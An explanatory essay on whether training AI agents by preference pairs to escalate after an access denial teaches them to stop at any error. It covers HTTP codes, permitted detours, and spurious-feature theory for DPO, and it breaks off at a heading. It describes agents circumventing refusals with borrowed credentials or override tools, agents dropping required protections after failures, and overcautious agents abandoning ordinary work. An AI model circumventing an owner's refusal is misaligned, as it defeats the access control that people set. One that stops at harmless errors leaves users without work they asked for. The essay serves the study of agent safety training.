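# Does training AI agents to escalate after a denial teach them to stop at any error?

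## What escalation training is and what a stop reflex would be

Escalation training teaches an AI agent to turn to a person when a computer system denies one of its actions. Developers train the agent on pairs of responses to the same denial. In one response, the agent stops, reports what happened and asks someone who can grant access. In the other, it bypasses the denial and finishes the job. The training makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Developers want this because some agents in everyday use have bypassed blocks that people set up on purpose.

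What an agent learns from such pairs is less clear. It may learn the principle that it should not work around a refusal from someone with authority over a file, an account or a machine. It may instead learn a *stop reflex*, a habit of stopping whenever text such as "403" or "permission denied" appears, or whenever anything goes wrong. Such an agent can pass every test of good conduct and then give up in the middle of ordinary work because a server was slow to reply.

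### The agent and the denied call

An AI agent is a language model, which by itself only produces text, together with software that acts on that text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how the two work together. The developer lists the operations that the model may request, such as reading a file or sending an email. A request for one of these operations, written in a fixed format, is a *tool call*. The developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation and add the outcome, the *tool result*, to the conversation. The model then makes its next call, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

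The model receives the developer's description of a tool and the text the tool returns, but never the code behind it. If a call fails, anything the model can work out about the reason must come from that text or from earlier in the conversation.

Suppose a company tells an agent to update a report in the company's shared storage. The agent opens the report, works out the new figures and tries to save them, but the tool call returns "403 permission denied". Web servers use the standard code 403 to turn down a request. In this case, the folder's administrator has limited editing to a few members of staff, and the agent's account is not on the list. This makes the denial a *refusal*, a block that expresses a decision by someone with authority over the resource, whatever words or code convey it.

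Many tool calls fail for reasons other than a refusal. A server takes too long, a service limits the number of requests per minute, or the model leaves out information the tool needs. These are *harmless errors*, and the right response is to retry or correct the request. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, if a weather request lacks a location, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologizing to the user. Anthropic also optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, and reports that the model recovers from errors more gracefully with those tools than with custom ones. So escalation training may well start from a model that already tends to keep trying after a failure, and it has to change that tendency only for refusals.

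### The chosen and the rejected response

The report example yields one *preference pair*, which is two responses to the same situation, one that the developers mark as *chosen* and one that they mark as *rejected*. In the chosen response the agent *escalates*, meaning it stops and hands the matter to a person who can decide or grant access. A useful escalation gives the recipient enough detail to settle the matter quickly. Here, the agent reports that the storage system denied the save, names the folder's administrator as the person who can allow it, and explains that the new figures are ready and only need to be saved.

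In the rejected response, the agent finds another credential that nobody gave it for this task and uses it to save the report. Judged by the report alone, this response is better, because the file now has the right figures. The fault is that the agent *circumvented* the refusal, meaning it got the refused result in a way the administrator meant to prevent.

Some alternative paths are acceptable. *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may access, lets developers choose how an agent handles a denial. In "Ask" mode, the agent requests the missing permission and, where it can, names the access it was denied. In "Skip" mode, it leaves the forbidden resource alone and either proposes another way to do the task or lets the user choose the next step. An agent could put the new figures into a draft for its user without entering the locked folder, whereas using a borrowed credential would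 mean entering it.

### Two opposite meanings of "escalation"

In computer security, "escalation" usually means nearly the opposite. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, describes privilege escalation as techniques "that adversaries use to gain higher-level permissions on a system or network". By that definition, the rejected response is the escalation, because the agent gets into the folder with rights its own account lacks.

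Research on agents uses "escalate" in both senses. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, gives them a tool called "escalate to human" for handing over a problem they cannot fix. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), an agent "escalates" when it switches to a more powerful administrative tool. A reader who sees "higher escalation rate" therefore has to check which behavior the rate measures. Using the plainer term *using greater privileges* for the security sense avoids the confusion.

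### How training uses a pair

A common method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods first train a separate model to score responses and then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to raise the score. DPO does without the separate scoring model and minimizes a single quantity, the loss:

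$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The situation $x$ consists of the task, the conversation so far and, in the example, the 403. The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected response is $y_l$ (for "losing"). The model in training gives a response the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the *reference model* gives it the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The reference model is a fixed copy, usually of the model before this training, so each fraction measures how far training has moved a response's probability from its starting point. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model close to the reference, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$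 averages over all the pairs in the data.

The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Before training, both fractions equal 1, so the difference between their logarithms is 0, $\sigma$ returns one half, and every pair has a loss of 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of asking the administrator and halves the probability of using the other credential. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises to 0.139 and the loss drops to 0.626. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the update gives more weight to pairs the model ranks more incorrectly.

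Developers supply the situation and the two responses, but the loss formula doesn't include the reason one response is better. It also averages only over the pairs in the data, so if every pair contains a refusal, the loss doesn't cover timeouts. What the trained model does on a timeout then depends on how its new tendency spreads to situations outside the data.

### Three rules that fit the pair

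At least three rules would make an agent give the chosen response in the report example. It could stop at every error, stop when certain words or codes appear, such as "403" or "permission denied", or stop when someone with authority over the resource has refused. Developers want the third rule, but the pair doesn't favor any of them, because all three lead to a stop at that point.

An agent that follows the every-error rule or the wording rule has a stop reflex. Under the wording rule, "403" is a *surface cue*, a text feature that correlates with refusals in the training data but does not make something a refusal.

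Suppose the storage system had returned "request timed out" when the agent tried to save the report. Nobody has refused anything, and a second attempt would probably succeed. Under the every-error rule, the agent stops and asks the administrator for help, though the administrator has nothing to approve or decide. Under the authority rule, the agent waits and tries again. Under the wording rule, it also tries again, but only because the message contains none of the words on its list. If the message had been "access to storage timed out", an agent that had learned to treat "access" as a cue would have stopped.

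So a timeout reveals the every-error rule but usually not the wording rule. Distinguishing the wording rule from the authority rule requires cases where the message's wording doesn't match the actual decision, as in the last two rows below.

| Situation | Stop at every error | Stop at certain words | Stop when someone with authority has refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The save returns "403 permission denied"; the administrator has restricted the folder | Stops | Stops | Stops |
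| The save times out | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |
| The save works, but a log that the agent consults contains an old "permission denied" line from an unrelated job | Carries on | Stops | Carries on |
| A note from the report's owner closes it to changes until an audit ends; the storage system would still accept a save | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |

The last row matters most for safety. An agent with either form of the stop reflex would overwrite the report against its owner's explicit decision, because no error occurred and no familiar code appeared. The reflex can therefore leave an agent not cautious enough, although people tend to think of it as excessive caution that wastes time.

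A trained model may not follow any of these rules consistently. It may stop at nearly every 403, some timeouts and the occasional missing file, in proportions that depend on its data and earlier training. An experimenter would measure how often it stops in each kind of situation to see which rules its behavior is closest to.

The authority rule is also the hardest of the three to learn from text. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that this is because the harm in an agent's action depends on whether the agent had the authority to act, which the action itself does not show. The command that saves the report is the same whether the administrator has allowed or forbidden the change. When a chatbot writes something dangerous, by contrast, the harm is in the words, which a model can learn to recognize. The paper argues that defenses designed for chatbots leave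 agents with a "surface reflex" that is triggered by harmless tasks while real attacks still get through. The paper is about a different kind of training, but the failure it describes is very close to a stop reflex.

A worked example in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* shows why the result of this training is difficult to measure. An agent had to correct the publication time of an article, but the publishing system was under temporary maintenance and returned a 503 error with an instruction to retry after 120 seconds. The untrained agent switched to an administrative override tool instead of waiting. A stop reflex would have prevented that misuse, so a test that counted only uses of the override tool would give the same perfect score to an agent that gave up at the first 503 and one that waited and finished the job.

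### Indirect evidence

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on pairs in which escalating is chosen and circumventing is rejected, and then counted how often they stop at harmless errors. Some related work covers part of this. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents with reinforcement learning on tool failures, some of which leave no way forward. In one run, the escalation rate rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after the training introduced those dead ends. The paper presents this rate as a check on the training and cautions that it does not measure whether stopping was correct, which a test for a stop reflex would need to measure. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewards agents for asking a person the right questions, and their questions became better targeted and more complete on new tasks. However, those agents faced unclear instructions rather than denials.

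The remaining evidence is indirect, and some of it is closer to the question than the rest. An agent can infer only so much about permission from the text of an error message. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) finds, in a simplified model, that DPO can lower its loss by relying on features that merely accompany the preferred response. This shows that preference pairs could teach a model a rule based on wording, but not how often a large model would learn one.

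The closest training experiment, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), applies DPO to pairs of agent runs. The rejected run ends at a call that a rule-checking program denies, and the chosen run completes the task without any such call. The agent thus learns to avoid forbidden calls, but the pairs contain no example of what to do after a denial.

Other experiments also train on cases where carrying on is right. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used DPO to teach an agent to admit that it lacked a tool instead of inventing one, and they added pairs that favor using an available tool over an evasive refusal. Escalation training would need similar pairs, but these concern missing tools. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) penalized agents for breaking stated limits during reinforcement learning and found that their restraint adapted when the limits widened.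 An agent under the authority rule should adapt in the same way, though Shen used no preference pairs.

The long record of training chat models to decline harmful requests is less directly relevant. These models also decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and researchers have tested whether training with reasons helps. Tests of existing agents are the next most relevant evidence. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) varies how risky a task looks separately from whether the agent may do it, which separates reactions to surface cues from reactions to permission. Such tests show what agents do, but seldom which part of their training caused it. Developers' reports of agents in use also seldom identify the cause, and they lack controlled comparisons, but they describe refusals that occurred in actual use.

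## What an error message reveals about permission

An agent that should stop only when someone with authority has refused must work out whether anyone has. Error messages are a poor guide to this. Some services return "403 Forbidden" when nobody has prohibited the request, and "404 Not Found" for private files that exist. Sometimes a request succeeds even though a person has prohibited it in writing.

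The numbers are status codes from HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use to exchange requests and replies. The HTTP standard defines the codes and large services document how they use them, so anyone can check how much they can conclude from a given code.

### What the standard says about 401 and 403

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, also called RFC 9110, defines code 401 to mean that a request lacked valid credentials, such as a password or an access token. The program that sent the request may try again with new ones. If it has already tried and the server repeats the demand, the program should show the server's message to the user. This rule for browsers and similar programs comes close to escalation.

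Code 403 means that the server understood the request and refuses to fulfill it. Under the HTTP standard, the program should not automatically repeat the request with the same credentials, but it may repeat it with different ones. The reason for the refusal may have nothing to do with credentials. The server can explain the reason in its reply but doesn't have to.

Reference works disagree about whether logging in again can help after a 403 error. According to MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a page in a widely used manual for web developers, it makes no difference. An older version of the standard also said that authorization would not help. A participant in the group revising it objected that this was false for most uses of the code, and Reschke, one of the editors, added the objection to the list of issues to settle. Both accounts probably appear in a language model's training text.

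HTTP allows a client to retry with different credentials, but that permission covers only the protocol. In the example of the locked report folder, an agent that repeats the save with another employee's token complies with HTTP but circumvents the administrator's decision.

A status code and the decision behind it can also differ in scope. By default, a status code applies only to the request it answers, according to *rfc9110*, the copy of the HTTP standard kept by the developers of the web cache Varnish. An administrator who closes a folder usually means to close it to every program that could write there, even though each program's request gets a separate reply. An agent therefore can't assume a second route is open just because only the first returned a 403. One 403 also doesn't show that the neighboring folder is closed, so abandoning the whole task may be a mistake too.

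### Codes that mislead

Fielding lets a server answer 404 instead of 403 when it wants to hide that a forbidden resource exists. GitHub, a service that stores software projects in "repositories", does this. Its *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains that a request for a private repository without proper authentication gets a 404, so that the reply doesn't confirm that the repository exists. A stray slash at the end of an address also produces a 404, so the same code can result from an owner's decision or a typing mistake.

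Rate limits, which cap how many requests a program may send in a given time, cause the opposite confusion. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) gives them their own code, 429, and the reply may include a "Retry-After" header, a separate line that gives the waiting time. But GitHub answers a program that exceeds its limits with either 429 or 403. When a 403 is only a rate limit, the reply also has a header showing that no requests remain or an error message about a "secondary rate limit". If a developer's tool passes only "403 Forbidden" to the model, the model doesn't receive that evidence.

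Amazon's storage service S3 returns a 403 error for some files that do not exist. According to AWS's *GetObject*, an account that requests a missing file gets a 404 if it has permission to list the contents of the storage area, or "bucket", and "403 Access Denied" if it does not. AWS re:Post's *Why Does S3 Return 403 Instead of 404* explains that this is deliberate, so that an account without listing permission cannot tell whether a file is missing or off limits. An account may therefore get a 403 for a missing file even when it is allowed to read every file that does exist.

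Sometimes the status code does not come from the service that holds the resource. The IETF, which publishes the HTTP standard, warns application designers that other components often generate these codes, such as a proxy that relays traffic or a server that is overloaded or "thinks it is under attack". A program that mistakes such a code for the application's own answer can be wrong about what happened. The IETF therefore advises designers to put the details of an error in the body or headers of the reply.

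### The four cases

Some refusals come with no error, like the owner's note that closed the report during an audit. A dataset's description may say that only the forecasting team can use it, even though the storage system would let any employee's account open it.

Whether a message contains familiar refusal wording and whether anyone has refused are thus separate questions, and together they give four cases.

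| Case | What happened | What the agent receives | Right next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a familiar code | An administrator limited a folder to certain staff | "403 permission denied" | Escalate |
| Refusal without a familiar code | A team reserved its dataset in a written note | The note, and no error | Leave the data alone and ask the team |
| Refusal without a familiar code | GitHub hides a private repository from an account without access | "404 Not Found" | Check the address and the token, then escalate |
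| Familiar code without a refusal | The agent sent GitHub too many requests | "403 Forbidden" | Wait as long as the reply directs, then retry |
| Familiar code without a refusal | The requested S3 file does not exist, and the account cannot list the bucket, as AWS describes | "403 Access Denied" | Check the file name against the task, then ask |
| Ordinary failure | A server is down for maintenance | "503 Service Unavailable" | Wait, then retry |
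| Ordinary failure | The agent put a stray slash in a GitHub address | "404 Not Found" | Correct the address |

No rule based on the code alone can get every row right, because 403 and 404 each appear both with and without a refusal. An agent can often do better by reading the whole reply and comparing it with the task. In the S3 row, though, the agent can't tell from the reply whether the file is missing or off limits, so once it has checked the name, it has good reason to ask, even though nobody has refused anything.

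Retrying can cause problems even after an ordinary failure. GitHub may ban a program that keeps sending requests while it is over its rate limit. A timeout can also leave a request's outcome unknown. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of ways to limit what agents may do, give the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item. If its order times out, the purchase may already have gone through, and a second order could buy another. The agent should check the original order with the shop before retrying, or retry with the same order identifier so that the shop can recognize a duplicate.

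### When carrying on after "permission denied" is right

An agent may get an error because it used the wrong path or account. AWS's *How can I troubleshoot the 404 "NoSuchKey" error from Amazon S3?* describes file names that contain hidden characters, such as a carriage return at the end. An agent that leaves out the hidden character requests a file that doesn't exist, and if it lacks permission to list files, it gets "403 Access Denied". Similarly, some GitHub access tokens work only for resources that belong to a particular owner, so an agent with one token for each of two clients can easily send the wrong one. In both cases, using the right name or token is an ordinary correction.

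The correction has to come from the task, as when the user named the file or assigned the second token to that client's work. An agent that tries addresses or tokens until one works has no such basis, and its success doesn't show that anyone meant to allow the request.

A user may also have given the agent a credential to use after a denial. If the user writes "use the archive account if the normal one can't read the old files", they have already anticipated a denial on the normal account, and escalating would waste their time. This permission only covers using the archive account to read the old files. It doesn't cover deleting them, or using a credential that the agent finds in a configuration file.

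A grant also can't exceed the user's own authority. Zhou and Zhang describe a grant as part of the user's authority, passed to the agent under stated conditions and within the organization's policy. In the locked-folder example, a user who isn't a permitted editor can't make the save legitimate by giving the agent a colleague's password.

Zhou and Zhang also separate information that helps an agent act within its grant from permission to go beyond it. A trusted directory can give an agent the address of the partner who is due to receive a report. If a document contains a request to copy in somebody else, following it would disclose the report more widely, and the document has no authority to approve that. The threshold for obeying a note should be lower when the note restricts access, because wrongly obeying a note that reserves a dataset usually leads to a question and a delay, while wrongly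 obeying one that opens it can expose the data.

Finally, the people responsible may have documented a fallback. Saxton (2026), in *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, describes a two-week trial of a new search tool in his home system of agents. The agents' instructions were to prefer the new tool and fall back to the old one if necessary. On the first day, he ran a scheduled job and found that the agent had no permission to use the new tool, because he had forgotten to add it to the list of allowed tools. The old tool was on the list, so the agents could follow their instructions exactly and return results that looked fine.

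If Saxton had not noticed, the trial would have compared the old tool with itself, and the only trace of the denial would have been one line in each job's transcript. The agents were allowed to fall back, and nobody had decided to keep them away from the new tool. But Saxton needed to know about the denial, and once he did, the fix took a minute. So an agent that takes a documented fallback should carry on and report the fallback. A training pair that offers only "stop and ask" and "carry on silently" leaves out this response.

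### Permitted detours and circumvention

A documented fallback is one kind of *permitted detour*, another way of doing the task that stays within what the agent may do. Zhou and Zhang state the general condition as a choice between plans. The agent looks for a plan $\pi$ such that

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad\text{and}\quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

Here $\Pi_q(g)$ is the set of plans that achieve the goal $g$ with quality at least $q$, $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions that the plan $\pi$ needs, and $G$ is the set of permissions the agent currently holds. If the search finds no permitted plan, the agent can ask for a specific extension of its permissions, offer a reduced result or ask for clarification. By this condition, an agent should look for a permitted way to do the task before it asks for more access, so escalating immediately after a denial is sometimes too early.

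Whether an action satisfies the formula depends on what counts as $G$. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools an agent can call from the actions it is authorized to take. If $G$ included every action that the agent's credentials make possible, using a token borrowed from an administrator would satisfy the formula.

A detour must also keep the protections of the original route. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, consider an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, but whose scanning service goes down. The agent may use another adequate scanner, but it may not upload the report unscanned, even though the outage is not a denial and the upload tool works. The order of steps can also matter. An agent that must copy a file before changing it may use any copying tool, but a copy made after the change no longer preserves the original. If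 no safe route remains, Ma and colleagues consider stopping correct.

The experiment consisted of 756 runs across seven models and twelve kinds of task, with services made to fail in some runs. When the failures targeted the protective services, agents dropped a required protection after the failure in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally, compared with 9 of 247 when failures came at random points. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still finished the task, so a test that checked only the finished work would have counted them as successes. Agents also skipped protections in a third of the runs without induced failures, so recovery from errors explains only part of the problem.

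Stopping at any error would have prevented the unsafe uploads that followed a failure, but it would also have left tasks unfinished that could have been completed safely. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues added a gate that blocked any unprotected action. Under service failures, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, completed 9 of 35 tasks when the gate only blocked and 21 of 33 when it also gave guidance on permitted ways to continue. The same recovery tools were available in both setups, so many of the abandoned tasks had a safe route that the agent did not take. The gain varied between models, and one of the four barely improved because it already finished nearly all its tasks with blocking alone.

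Detours can be hard to judge. In the locked-folder example, the agent could give its user a draft. If the administrator locked the folder only to keep its files tidy, the draft does no harm. If the lock is there to keep new figures from circulating before an audit ends, emailing the draft to the whole department defeats its purpose, even if the agent never touches the folder. The same steps are a permitted detour in the first case and circumvention in the second, but the agent gets "403 permission denied" in both. It helps a great deal if the server gives a reason. In an example from MDN, the body of a 403 reply explains that deleting users requires the administrator role.

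### When a block may be an accident

Suppose an agent has to correct a date in a shared file and finds the file marked read-only. A colleague may have marked it to protect a final version, but the mark may also be left over from a backup or come from a program that marks every file it creates. If the agent's account owns the file, the agent can usually remove the mark with one command, but that doesn't show whether it should.

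On one view, an agent in doubt should ask. The user or the file's owner can often answer in seconds, while an agent that guesses wrong may overwrite something a person meant to keep. The agent's judgment is also biased, because it is trying to finish the task and can do so if it decides the error was "probably an accident".

On the other view, the agent should first investigate within its permissions. The answer may be in the file's opening lines, the project's instructions or the change history, and reading them alters nothing. People who are asked about every odd file may start approving requests without reading them. Zhou and Zhang list frequent approval requests as an open problem. They suggest authorizing limited exploration first, and reserving questions for extra permissions and for ambiguities that affect whether an action is authorized.

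The two views agree in most cases, because reading the project's instructions and then asking satisfies both. They disagree when the investigation suggests an accident without proving it, for example when every file in the folder is read-only and all of them came from the same backup. The right choice then depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. Removing the read-only mark from a copy that the agent made itself risks little, but when a shared file has no earlier version to restore, asking a short question is a small burden compared with the possible loss. Reading the change record counts as investigation, but removing the mark "to see whether it works" is already the disputed act.

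Developers who write preference pairs have to decide before training begins when an agent should ask about a read-only file and when it should remove the mark itself. If they always prefer asking at once, they reward the agent for stopping before it has checked why the file is read-only. If they always prefer removing the mark, they reward it for overriding protections that colleagues set on purpose.

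## Why preference pairs can teach the wording of an error

Even if developers settle every hard case, such as the read-only file, and mark the right response as chosen in every pair, training can still teach the wording rule instead of the authority rule. Both rules fit the pairs if every refusal in the data contains "403". Researchers have worked out when this happens in a model simple enough to solve with algebra. They tested their predictions on hotel choices and emojis, not on error messages, so applying the results to escalation training is an inference.

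### Core and spurious features

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by a list of numbers called features. *Core features*, which the paper calls causal, determine which response is better. *Spurious features* correlate with the better response in the training data but do not determine it. In a choice between two hotels, price and distance are core, and lobby size is spurious. The paper's simplified model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Such a model is called *log-linear*.

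In a log-linear model, the DPO loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi\right)$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features, and $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights relative to the reference model. This is logistic regression, so training fits the weights that best predict which of two responses was chosen.

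Both responses in a pair answer the same situation, so a feature such as "the tool result contains 403" has the same value for both and cancels out in the subtraction. The error text can affect training only in combination with the response, as in "the response stops and the tool result contains 403". The chosen response has that feature and the rejected one lacks it, so the feature does not cancel and can gain weight. The feature developers want the model to use, "the response stops and someone has refused", can gain weight in the same way.

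### Two routes to a spurious weight

Moya and colleagues solve for the weights at which training settles. With one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, their result for the spurious weight reduces to

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

The averages $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ measure how much more of each feature the chosen responses have than the rejected ones. $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are the average squared differences, and $\Sigma_{sc}$ is the average product of the two differences, which measures how much they tend to occur together across pairs.

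In the *mean route*, chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average, so $\mu_s$ is not zero. The feature's weight starts to move at the first update, because DPO then pushes the weights in the direction of the average difference. In the *leakage route*, the spurious feature correlates with the core feature. The model can then use one to adjust for the other, so the spurious feature gains weight even if it favors neither side on average. Because of the minus sign in the formula, leakage can also push the weight below zero and make the model disfavor the feature.

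Escalation pairs that contain only coded refusals have both problems in an extreme form. The chosen response always stops when a code appears, the rejected one never does, and the code always accompanies a refusal. Nothing in the data then separates the two features, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) contains a related proof that, in models that recommend products, the weight on a spurious feature grows throughout DPO if that feature is more strongly associated with the preferred item than with the rejected one.

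The theorem of Moya and colleagues holds "generically", which excludes cases where the two routes cancel exactly. In one important such case, the better response depends on the core features through a logistic rule, the model can read those features exactly, and the features do not always occur together. Logistic regression with unlimited data then recovers the true rule and gives the cue no weight. But an agent usually has to infer whether anyone has refused, while "403" appears in plain text. When the cue is easier to read than the fact it stands for, it helps predict the preferred response, and a model that fits the pairs well will use it.

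### Why more of the same pairs does not help

Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall in use into two parts. One comes from training on a limited sample of pairs, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from the difference between the training data and the situations where the model is later used. To a first approximation, this second part depends on the weight the model gives the spurious feature, multiplied by the change in that feature's average, and not on the number of pairs. Adding pairs from the same source brings the model closer to the same mistaken weights.

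One experiment tested this with a small neural network that received core and spurious features scrambled together. At test time, the correlation from training was reversed, so the spurious features pointed to the worse response. The network chose correctly about 25% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, and its accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

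Pairs that look varied can have the same defect. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, study datasets in which one model writes every chosen response and a smaller model writes every rejected one. Suppose a feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share $p_c$ of the first model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the second's. Someone who sees only that feature can then pick the winner with accuracy

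$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the shares are 90% and 10%, the accuracy is 90% regardless of the dataset's size. When Curci and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of this kind, its average benchmark score fell by 0.14 points. The score rose by 4.80 points when they used the original dataset, in which another model had ranked responses from many models. They recovered part of the gap for most of the models they trained by having more than two models write the responses, while still marking the larger model's response as chosen without asking a judge.

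The variety also has to occur within each kind of task. If a cue marks the chosen response in coding tasks and the rejected one in mathematics, it is balanced over the whole dataset, but a model can still use it by recognizing the task. Similarly, if every real refusal in the escalation data involves file storage and every harmless 403 comes from a web search, an agent could learn to stop at any 403 from storage.

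### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the three rules get mixed up. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose an agent either stops and asks or carries on, and that training changes its log-odds of stopping, the logarithm of the chance of stopping divided by the chance of carrying on, by

$$a+bE+cR$$

$E$ is 1 if the agent has received familiar error text and 0 otherwise. $R$ is 1 if someone with authority has refused and 0 otherwise. The number $a$ measures the agent's general tendency to stop, $b$ its reaction to the wording and $c$ its reaction to the refusal. An agent with a stop reflex has a high $a$ or $b$.

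If every pair contains a coded refusal, then $E=R=1$ and the loss depends only on the sum $a+b+c$, so raising $a$ alone by 3 fits the data as well as raising $c$ alone by 3. DPO starts with all three at zero and raises each by the same amount at every update, so they stay equal.

Such pairs also set no upper limit on $a$, $b$ and $c$. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model with the lowest loss multiplies a response's original probability by a power of $\pi_w/\pi_l$, where $\pi_w$ is the response's frequency among chosen responses and $\pi_l$ is its frequency among rejected ones. If stopping appears only among chosen responses, this ratio is infinite, so the length of training determines how far $a$, $b$ and $c$ rise.

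Suppose the agent originally stopped 10% of the time in every situation, a log-odds of −2.20, and training ends when each number equals 1. At a coded refusal, the log-odds rise by 3 to 0.80, so the agent stops 69% of the time. At a familiar code without a refusal, or a refusal without a code, they rise by 2, so it stops 45% of the time. At a timeout they rise by 1, so it stops 23% of the time, more than twice as often as before, although the training data contained no timeouts. If training on the same pairs continues until each number is 2, the agent stops at 98% of coded refusals, 86% of familiar codes without a refusal and 45% of timeouts.

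Developers might then add timeouts and other ordinary failures as *counterexample pairs*, in which carrying on is chosen and stopping is rejected. Suppose the model must prefer the chosen response in each pair by a margin of at least 1, so that $a+b+c\ge 1$ for coded refusals and $a\le -1$ for ordinary failures. In long training, a log-linear model approaches the proportions of the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is $a=-1$, $b=1$, $c=1$. The counterexamples correct the general tendency to stop, but $b$ and $c$ are still equal because no pair has a code without a refusal or a refusal without a code.

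Covering all four cases adds two conditions, $a+b\le -1$ for a misleading code and $a+c\ge 1$ for a refusal without a code. The smallest solution becomes $a=-1$, $b=0$, $c=2$, and the wording no longer has any effect. The table gives the resulting chances of stopping, with each solution multiplied by three so that all three datasets have the same effect on coded refusals as in the first calculation.

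| Situation | Coded refusals only ($a=b=c=1$) | Ordinary failures added ($a=-3$, $b=c=3$) | All four cases ($a=-3$, $b=0$, $c=6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a familiar code | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Familiar code without a refusal | 45% | 10% | under 1% |
| Refusal without a familiar code | 45% | 10% | 69% |
| Ordinary failure | 23% | under 1% | under 1% |

The last two agents would score the same on a test made up of coded refusals and timeouts. But the agent in the middle column is no more likely than before training to respect a refusal that someone wrote in a note.

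### Ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called *tie training*. A *tie* is a pair of responses to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature. Developers randomly label one response as chosen and add the pair to the ordinary data, without changing the DPO loss.

The effect of random labels depends on what the model already prefers. Suppose a spurious feature gives one response in a tie a margin of 2 over the other. A label that agrees with this preference strengthens it with an update of relative size 0.12, while a label that disagrees weakens it with an update of relative size 0.88. Over many ties, these updates shrink the preference until the model is indifferent between the two responses. They don't directly change the core weights, because the core features are the same in both responses.

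In the simplest case, tie training multiplies the spurious weights by at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how much the spurious features vary in ordinary pairs and in ties. With 30% ties that vary five times as much, the spurious weights fall to about a third. The bound needs an extra technical condition, which rules out ties that strengthen the forces behind the spurious weights.

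The largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, and 5,000 invented choices between two hotels. Attributes such as building age and lobby size had no effect on a hotel's true quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in training. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on hotels similar to those in training, 74% when the correlation was absent and 64% when it was reversed. When ties made up 30% of the data, the figures were 92%, 83% and 87%. In separate runs, making 10% of the data ties raised accuracy by 11.4 points when the correlation was reversed. The neural network that had stayed at 25% accuracy reached about 70% when a quarter of the data were ties and there were enough pairs.

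The choice of ties also matters. If a model already scores both responses in a tie equally, training on that tie changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then adds the ties where that model's scores for the two equal responses differ most. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy under reversal on the hotel task was 92.1%, against 74.6% with 500 ties picked at random. A second task paired safe and unsafe answers and put more emojis in the safe ones during training. On that task, accuracy under reversal was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The method assumes that developers already have a pool of reliable ties.

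Ties work well for features of the response itself. If two escalations are equally good, but one quotes "403" and the other says that the folder is restricted, a tie between them stops the model from favoring the quotation. It is harder to use ties to change how the model reacts to an error's wording, because both responses follow the same tool result. A tie would have to treat stopping and carrying on after a familiar code as equally good. That may be true of an ambiguous 403 where asking takes about as long as checking. But if nobody has refused and another attempt would work, carrying on is better, and a random label would be wrong half the time.

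### Counterexamples and inverted pairs

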